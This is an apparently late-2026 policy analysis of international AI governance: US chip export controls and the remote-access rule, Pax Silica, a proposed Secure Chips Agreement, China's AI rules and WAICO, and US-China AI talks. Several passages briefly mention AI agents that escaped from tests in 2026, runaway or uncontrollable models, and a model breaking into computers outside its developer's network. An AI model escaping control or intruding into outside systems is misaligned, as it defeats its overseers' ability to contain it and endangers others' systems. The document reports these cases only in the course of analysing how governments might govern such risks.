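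This cooperation is now under strain. The proposed MATCH Act would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of immersion machines in China, and Congress is adding it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose the act, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The coalition consists of eight large European companies that want to make Europe less dependent on both the United States and China. Farrell and Newman would have expected this, because a state that uses a hub against others gives them a reason to find ways to bypass it.

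### A worldwide quota, then sales to China

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend its controls on China to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, among them Japan, Britain and Taiwan, had almost unrestricted access. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes had no access. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle tier and had national quotas. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares these quotas to Allied rationing in the First World War.

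Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and close allies and put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A company with a million chips could have placed up to 70,000 in India. Authorised data centres had to meet security conditions. The framework also included the first American control on model weights, which applied only to the most advanced closed models. No government had come closer to making access to chips depend on how carefully the buyer guarded its AI.

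The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chip companies, attacked it as "a worldwide licensing regime with a country-by-country quota system" that covered mainstream products as well as frontier ones. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. With the announcement, BIS also used the controls against the main Chinese substitute for American chips. It warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, anywhere, "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

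The administration then slightly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a strong processor but no longer the company's best. Under the conditions in Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, so 600,000 H200s sold at home would allow at most 300,000 for China and Macau. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

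None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models that Chinese buyers might train. The change also shows a weakness of rules that rest on one country's law. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted their own companies partly at Washington's request, but they had no formal say when Washington relaxed its own restrictions. That same month, Congress moved toward tighter controls when the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority. The Act would extend the controls to rented computing power (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

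### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies had found that they could rent time on chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 controls barred exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention data centres that keep the chips and sell time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of that capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

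BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force three days later, closes most of this gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, most importantly China.

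BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together. Two sites that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese firm score 6.3 million each, which is allowed. If they share work over a network, their combined score of 12.7 million requires a licence.

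This is a low threshold. At 16-bit precision, it equals a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run that achieves 40 percent of that would take just over a year to reach the EU's presumption of systemic risk (10^25 operations) and more than ten years to reach California's frontier threshold (10^26). A Chinese firm could rent smaller clusters from many unconnected data centres, but joining them for a single training run would probably make them linked.

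Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad. For example, if a data centre in Jakarta takes on a large Chinese client next year, it will need American permission for chips it has owned since 2024. Centres already serving such clients have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

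The exemptions are narrow but important:

- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, need no licence under the data-centre rule. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that this excludes any system that generates new content.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but companies with American parents are exempt from this requirement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that these recipients must report monthly.
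- Data centres inside the United States fall outside the new control, since their chips have not left the country. A Chinese company could in principle still rent H100s in Texas.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in its export system. When BIS reviews licences for the five named countries, it considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and works with BIS. Around the time of the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule rewards this kind of change, though the announcement does not prove that Washington caused it.

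Companies may contest BIS's claim that its 2023 wording already prohibited some of these rental deals, a reading that would make years of apparently lawful business illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims significant but contestable. The firm also reports that BIS repealed most of the 2025 framework, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States thus widened its power over chips and gave up its one standing rule for models. It can still restrict a particular model by private letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

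### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the American attempt to organise willing partners around the same supply chain. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said the group would reduce "coercive dependencies" and was not meant to isolate any country. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in June 2026 that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had also joined.

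On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They call the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavour" and plan five working groups, which The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists:

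- policies that favour innovation;
- AI adoption in key sectors;
- supply chain cooperation;
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The last group could take up the safety of models, but its title suggests protection from theft and sabotage at least as much.

The declaration's wording suggests that it is not legally binding. The text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) calls the signatories "participants", where a treaty would normally call them "parties", and they "declare our common understanding" about what needs protection. On enforcement, they reaffirm cooperation on "our respective policies". Any legal force therefore comes from each country's own export, investment and security laws. A participant that let smuggled chips through would disappoint its partners and might provoke a response from BIS, but it would not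 have broken a treaty.

Anews reports that Helberg told the *Financial Times* that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the declaration the following week. Their signatures were still unconfirmed in early December. Joining Pax Silica in June did not commit the Europeans to the November text, and the dispute over ASML gives at least the Dutch a reason for caution.

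Partner countries are not exempt from the controls either. The press release for the remote-access rule, BIS (2026), has the same date as the declaration, so Singapore signed up to a shared endeavour and was listed as one of five diversion risks in the same weekend. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates except in deals among preapproved entities. It also predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips, because they cannot qualify as "authorized" designers. Only those that already hold a separate "approved" status would avoid the disruption.

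These details only partly fit Stone and colleagues' model, in which a very large leader should form a small coalition that demands a lot of its members. The United States has a small coalition, but the declaration demands little. The demanding rules are in American law, which applies to members and outsiders alike, and Washington did not need the coalition's agreement to write them. China still objected to the coalition, and its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI.

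### Enforcement without a safety rule

There is a good case that the chip controls are the first enforced international regime for AI. They date from 2022, before the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. They apply across borders, and several governments run parallel controls. They have also changed what developers can build, since Chinese firms have had to train on weaker, fewer, rented or smuggled chips. Violators have faced punishment. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

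The objection is that these measures govern who gets chips but not how they use them. Export rules do not stop a developer in California from buying as many chips as it can afford and training a model that helps people make pathogens. Chinese companies face the same licence requirement whatever their safety records. The agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 came from American companies, which can buy chips freely under the controls.

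BIS would reply that safety is part of its purpose. The November rule cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which also appear in the state laws on frontier AI. Keeping computing power from some developers may lower those risks by limiting who can build dangerous models. But the controls exclude rivals regardless of their conduct and do nothing about accidents at the companies that remain. They look like the rules Krasner and Gilpin would expect from a dominant state. They cost the United States some chip sales, but they protect its lead and barely restrain its own developers.

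The controls easily pass the tests of legal force and enforcement. They pass the constraint test for Chinese developers but not for American ones. Whether they cover a host state depends on the definition of "cover", because they are United States law but mainly protect American developers, and China never accepted them.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would use these arrangements to promote safety by reserving the best chips for countries with certified AI regulation. A new International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier developers. That regulation would first require developers to notify the government before a large training run, report on security and large data centres, and share the results of safety tests. It could later require advance approval and audits. In one auditing method he cites, an inspector sends cryptographic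 challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, though the inspector learns nothing about the work itself.

Belfield sets out four phases for the agreement. Parts of the first two already exist in American law or elsewhere, but nobody designed them for this purpose.

| Phase | Closest existing measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unique IDs and a register of advanced chips | Monthly reports on some shipments; Malaysia's planned disclosure of imports | One register that covers every country |
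| Chain of custody and random audits | Customer checks at foreign data centres; laboratory tests of H200 shipments | Inspectors who do not answer to Washington alone |
| Security features on the chips, such as location tracking | None among the main provisions of the November rule | A common technical standard |
| Chip access tied to the agency's safeguards | BIS's review of a country's export controls | Any condition about the safety of models |

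The agreement would work only if countries could not easily get chips another way. Let *V* be the value to a country of full access to advanced chips, *r* the share of that value it can obtain without permission, and *c* what certification would cost it. The country should accept certification when

V × (1 − r) > c.

If *V* is 100 and *r* is one third, which is roughly the smuggled share of China's computing power in Epoch's median estimate, a country that refuses loses 67. A government that puts the burden of certification at 20 will accept, but one that puts the danger of foreign inspectors at 70 will refuse. If smuggling, renting and home-made chips raise *r* to 0.85, a country that refuses loses only 15, and both governments will refuse. If customs officers stopped most of the smuggling and *r* fell to 0.1, it would lose 90, and both would accept. Only a government that put the danger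 of inspection above 100 would refuse however strict enforcement was. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this example the agreement depends heavily on enforcement at the border.

The evidence on substitution is mixed. Huawei produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power, so *r* is low for training frontier models. It is higher for running models, where developers can make better use of weaker chips. Foreign foundries have also weakened the controls. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a part made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The November rule gives foundries fewer ways to treat such orders as uncontrolled. Selling H200s to China raises its computing power for now but may slow its search for substitutes, and it uses up part of what Washington could offer in a later bargain.

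The larger obstacle is that the United States, which controls the chips, could not currently meet the standard that the agreement would set for buyers. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, a presidential order required American developers to notify the government of the largest training runs and share their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his administration then abandoned the 2025 framework, which set security conditions for data centres. Congress has not replaced either with anything comparable. BIS could start by considering a country's rules on training and testing when it reviews licences, but it would then be asking Brazil and Singapore questions about frontier safety law that the United States could not answer well itself.

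## China's domestic rules and its proposed world AI organization

China is the other host state, and its binding rules for generative AI took effect two years before California passed a law on frontier developers. It has also founded a treaty organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The domestic rules can stop a Chinese company from launching a model, but WAICO appears to require very little of its members.

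### What a developer must do before launching in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began regulating AI with rules on recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion have had to register them within ten working days of launch and explain how they work. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply the same registration to chatbots and similar products and add a security assessment. Developers must train on lawfully obtained data and keep their models from producing banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. If a model produces such content, the developer must stop it, retrain the model and report it.

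A February 2024 technical document, which became a national standard in 2025, describes the assessment. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts 1,000 of them, drawn at random, to the model. At least 900 of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge applications. It mainly covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of personal rights, so a model could pass and still be good at finding security holes in software.

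These rules have affected when companies release models. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after receiving official approval. It is hard to find an equally clear delay caused by the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. There is therefore a strong case that China's rules were the first binding ones to constrain leading developers in a host state. But they mostly restrict what a model may tell the public, whereas other countries want international rules because of different dangers.

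Later rules also mainly govern products. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Rules for human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft of these rules would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to bring in a human if a user threatened suicide.

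Chinese officials began addressing the risk that AI systems escape human control more recently. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's direction, covers this risk. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but leaves the details to regulators. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

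### How far Chinese rules reach abroad

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. If an American company offered an unregistered chatbot in Shanghai, the regulator could have it blocked. This power has little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their products there, but it affects resellers. In 2024 regulators in Chongqing ordered a local company to stop selling access to ChatGPT without the required assessment.

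The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer in Hangzhou could therefore train a model, run it internally and sell it only to customers in Brazil without registering it under these measures. The EU's law has a similar gap, but California's does not.

Some Chinese rules affect how models behave abroad. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, foreign users found that it avoided certain political questions even when they ran it on their own computers. A few weeks later, the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to remove that restriction. Chinese law influenced the model that foreign users first received, but because the weights were open, it could not stop them from changing the model.

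China can also restrict exports. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology to its list of controlled exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. It could also restrict exports of model weights, but that would conflict with its promotion of open models abroad.

### From a speech in Shanghai to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. China released a 13-point action plan for global AI governance at the same conference, according to Jamestown Foundation (2026). Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that officials presented the proposed body as a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, which they called the main channel for AI governance. WAICO would respect national sovereignty and let each member develop AI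 in line with its own circumstances.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, although WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The agreement had 38 signatories by mid-August.

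The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision reprinted in Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running, according to Yicai (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti.ru (2026) reports.

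It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it. The date more likely applies only to the decree, because China had become the first country to ratify the agreement less than three weeks earlier, and treaties with dozens of signatories rarely enter into force that quickly.

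### A binding treaty with few apparent duties

The agreement establishes a Shanghai-based body that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls an "independent intergovernmental international organization" (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Klerk.ru describes its work as helping countries exchange experience and technology, coordinating their national AI strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. InfoCom adds the aim of keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. Neither account mentions a power to inspect developers, set compulsory safety standards or penalise members.

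Members will probably have the usual duties of membership in an international organisation, such as contributing to its budget and granting its staff legal immunity. These duties would be binding, but they would concern the organisation rather than AI. If Alibaba trained a dangerous model next year, nothing in the published descriptions would let Brazil or Tanzania demand test results from the company.

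China is apparently the first host state to ratify a treaty devoted to AI, since the United States has signed the Council of Europe's treaty but not ratified it. This formally puts China ahead on the third of the five tests, although the treaty seems unlikely to change how Chinese companies build or release AI systems.

WAICO could gain stronger functions later, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty depended on agreement between the two leading powers, and the United States is not in WAICO. In the meantime, WAICO could influence its members without binding them. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that it can shape how countries adopt AI without any official authority.

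### What members get

When Li proposed the organisation, he warned that AI could become a monopoly. China is mostly offering practical help. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and open-source models as the attractions. The day after the signing ceremony in 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Guo said in November that the organisation would focus on building capacity in the Global South (the world's poorer countries).

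But a country can get much of this without joining. Anyone can download an open Chinese model, and Xi offered the training to developing countries in general. Membership may bring priority, contacts and some influence over joint projects. That explains why 38 governments were willing to sign within a few weeks, and why China could hardly have asked them for much in return. The United States has far more leverage through its control over advanced chips.

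China has less to offer in hardware. Huawei presented a large AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the 2026 conference. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concludes that the limits on China's computing power are real but that its AI industry is adapting to them. Chinese companies still want more advanced chips than they can get at home, so sending a large system to Ethiopia or Pakistan leaves one fewer for Alibaba or Tencent.

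Fang and Zhang describe China's strategy as centred on development, pursued through infrastructure and standards. They expect the rivalry with the United States to depend mainly on which power can attract and keep followers. WAICO's signatures are weak evidence that China can do so, since a government can sign without accepting Chinese rules for AI.

### The precedent of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

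China has founded a large international organisation over American objections before. In October 2013, Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) to lend for projects such as roads and power stations. China and other developing countries had for years wanted more votes in the existing lenders. International Monetary Fund members agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards them, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, when the AIIB's founding treaty was about to enter into force.

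The Obama administration urged its allies to stay out. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. Australia and South Korea joined too, but Japan and the United States did not.

| | Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | October 2013 | July 2025 |
| Founding text signed | June 2015, by 50 countries | July 2026, by 29 countries |
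| In force | December 2015 | Unclear; China ratified in November 2026 |
| G7 members among the founders | Britain, France, Germany and Italy | None |
| What members receive | Loans, contracts and votes | Training, joint projects and technical help |
| Main duty | Paying for their shares | Apparently only the ordinary duties of membership |

European governments joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank despite American pressure because they wanted contracts for their companies and a say in how the bank, with planned capital of $100 billion, would operate. China accepted stricter lending standards partly to win them over, though it kept more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions. The bank then financed many of its early projects jointly with its supposed rivals, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank.

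WAICO has no capital or contracts comparable to the bank's, so rich countries have little reason to join and help shape its rules. According to The Business Times, no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories. The Washington Examiner's *China's AI strength is growing as America stunts our own* points out that India is also absent, even though it is the bank's second-largest shareholder. The bank became more like existing lenders because members with other options insisted on it, and WAICO may not face that pressure.

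### Parity or dissatisfaction

The dates don't fit well with power transition theory, which suggests that a dissatisfied China should build rival institutions as it catches up. At market exchange rates, China's economy was less than three-fifths the size of America's when Xi proposed the bank. It reached about three-quarters in 2021 but had fallen back to roughly two-thirds by the time Li proposed WAICO. China's share of the world's AI computing power was also falling. Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, so someone could still defend the theory by measuring parity by models, but choosing the measure afterwards makes the theory very hard to refute.

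Dissatisfaction with existing institutions explains the timing better. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane argue that a coalition uses one international institution to challenge the rules or mission of another when it is unhappy with the existing institution, cannot easily change it from inside and has a credible alternative. The coalition can take the issue to another existing body, which they call regime shifting, or found a new one, which they call competitive regime creation. Germany, Denmark and Spain founded a new one in 2009, although none of them was a challenger close to matching the United States in power. They led the creation of a renewable energy agency because they thought the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power.

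The investment bank fits this account well, because Congress had blocked reform of an older institution for five years. WAICO fits it only partly. China had reason to be unhappy with American chip controls and with AI rules written in the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, where it had no seat. But it already has a veto in the UN Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly, so it could have kept working through the UN. Under the theory of institutional choice, China should have created a new body only after that had failed.

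China may instead mainly want more influence in existing bodies. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes WAICO as a place to make China's approach to AI seem normal, so that members will promote it in forums that matter more. CEIAS also says China prefers the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement in which governments have the main say, to the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and campaign groups take part alongside governments. If CEIAS is right, WAICO combines Morse and Keohane's two strategies, because the new body helps China win arguments in older ones.

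China's preference for non-binding forms supports this reading. Its 2025 action plan imposes no legal duties. The AI declaration of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and Pakistan, imposes none either (printed in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). WAICO is a treaty, but it seems to bind members only to the organization, without restricting their AI policies. These texts give little reason to expect that China would accept outside inspection of its developers. This preference could change if Chinese leaders came to see losing control of AI as a threat to their own rule, since their domestic regulators already review models before launch.

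### Choosing a side or joining both

In August 2026, the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The article doesn't show that Washington sent the letter. Few countries appear to have been in both camps anyway. News and government accounts name 21 of WAICO's 38 signatories, and none of those 21 has joined Pax Silica.

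The countries that joined WAICO have not necessarily sided with China. Most were never likely to be invited into Pax Silica, a group built around chipmakers, investors and close American partners. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States also signed. Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO, but companies in both countries still want American chips. The American licence requirement of November applies to both countries, but it also applies to Singapore, a Pax Silica member, so it is not evidence that the United States is punishing them for joining WAICO.

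Most of these governments risk little by joining WAICO as long as membership requires little of them and Washington does not carry out its threat. Brazil's or Vietnam's choice would be more informative if members had to adopt Chinese technical standards, or if the United States refused to sell them chips. Until one of those things happens, the number of signatories mainly indicates how many countries want help with AI from whoever offers it.

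## Direct talks between the United States and China

WAICO has no American member and Pax Silica has no Chinese one, so neither group can bring both countries' developers under one rule. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could do so, and if each government enforced it at home, it would reach nearly every frontier developer without any other country's consent. The two governments first held talks on AI in 2024, and their presidents discussed it at three summits in 2026, but they have not published anything that obliges either of them to act.

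### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

According to Fudan University, President Biden and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and each side published its own summary. No second session took place before Biden left office.

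The one specific result of those years came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. Neither gave up much, since American policy already required a human in the loop and neither government had an obvious reason to hand the decision to a machine. The statement also did not cover AI systems that inform the decision. An AI early-warning system that mistook a satellite launch for an attack could still mislead a president deciding how to respond.

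The talks resumed under President Trump. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation.

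The subject thus went to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

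### Two accounts of the same agreements

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both the next day, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments gave similar accounts in September, but their accounts diverged after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

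| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue, a term both leaders accepted | AI dialogue; Beijing "respects" the American wording |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no opening date | Agreed, with no opening date |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must stay under human control; no mention of weapons |
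| Rules, after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", without details | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |

The disagreement over the name is harmless. The one over military AI matters more, because only the American side has described a specific promise.

### Shenzhen, and what is planned for Miami

Bessent had raised expectations in a speech on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he has suggested later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state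 groups.

Xi called at the Shenzhen meeting for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed more specifically that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

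Even on Bessent's account, the promise is hard to interpret. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole. Suppose an officer authorises an attack at noon and a swarm of drones picks 200 targets that afternoon. A human would have taken part in the decision, even though the drones chose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have yet to settle which operations count as major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

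Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference the same day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them, or how they would apply in the two countries.

It is doubtful whether either September arrangement was working by early December. The dialogue had at least one session, in September. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may count as the exchange promised for November, but neither government has published an agenda or results for a separate session of experts. The incident channel looks even less advanced. In September, InfoCom pointed out that the announcement did not define an incident or specify what information the two sides would share. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds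 Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government has since announced that the channel has opened.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend (AiF, 2026, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*). The G20 will probably not produce AI rules. Sources said in July that the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). In September a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced an AI text for the presidents to sign in Miami. The two countries' trade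 truce is also a more urgent subject, because it expires on 10 January.

### Why none of this is law

A document can be a treaty without being called one. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, because they recorded commitments both had accepted. A spoken promise can also bind a state. In 1933 the court's predecessor ruled that Norway could not contest Danish sovereignty over Greenland, partly because Norway's foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat in 1919 that his government would make no difficulties over the claim.

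The Shenzhen understanding could therefore be binding in theory, even though nobody wrote it down. But the Norwegian minister made a definite statement, which he recorded himself and Norway did not deny, whereas China has not confirmed the promise on military AI that Bessent described. China's own account contains only a general aim.

The September texts are clearer, but they require very little. A government could attend a meeting, reveal nothing, and still have exchanged views as the text describes. The agreement to set up a channel comes closer to an obligation, but it has no deadline and does not require anyone to use the channel. A government that learned of a runaway model and kept quiet would embarrass itself but would not break any known rule. The Lima statement was also a declaration of policy, though a clearer one.

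### What a binding deal would need

A deal needs terms precise enough that both sides can recognise a breach. A duty to report any "serious incident" would be too vague. A better clause might require a government to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that a model in training or testing had broken into a computer outside its developer's network. A cap on training computation would be just as precise but much harder to check.

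Second, each side needs a reasonable chance of catching the other if it cheats. Suppose that complying with a deal is worth 3 to a government, cheating undetected is worth 5 and getting caught is worth 1. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating is worth on average

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p.

Compliance is worth at least as much as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, or when *p* is at least 50 percent. If *p* is 30 percent, cheating is worth 3.8 and compliance 3, so the government cheats. If *p* rises to 70 percent, the value of cheating falls to 2.2 and the government complies.

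The detection threshold rises with the stakes. If a secret training run would bring a decisive lead worth 9 instead of 5, detection would have to be 75 percent likely. If the other side only protested a breach, leaving a cheat who got caught with 2.5, the original threshold would rise from 50 to 80 percent. Better sensors therefore can't make up for a weak response. Both governments can respond strongly, the United States by withholding chips and China by withholding critical minerals. But they already use these measures in their trade dispute, and a penalty that a country would suffer anyway does not deter it from cheating on AI.

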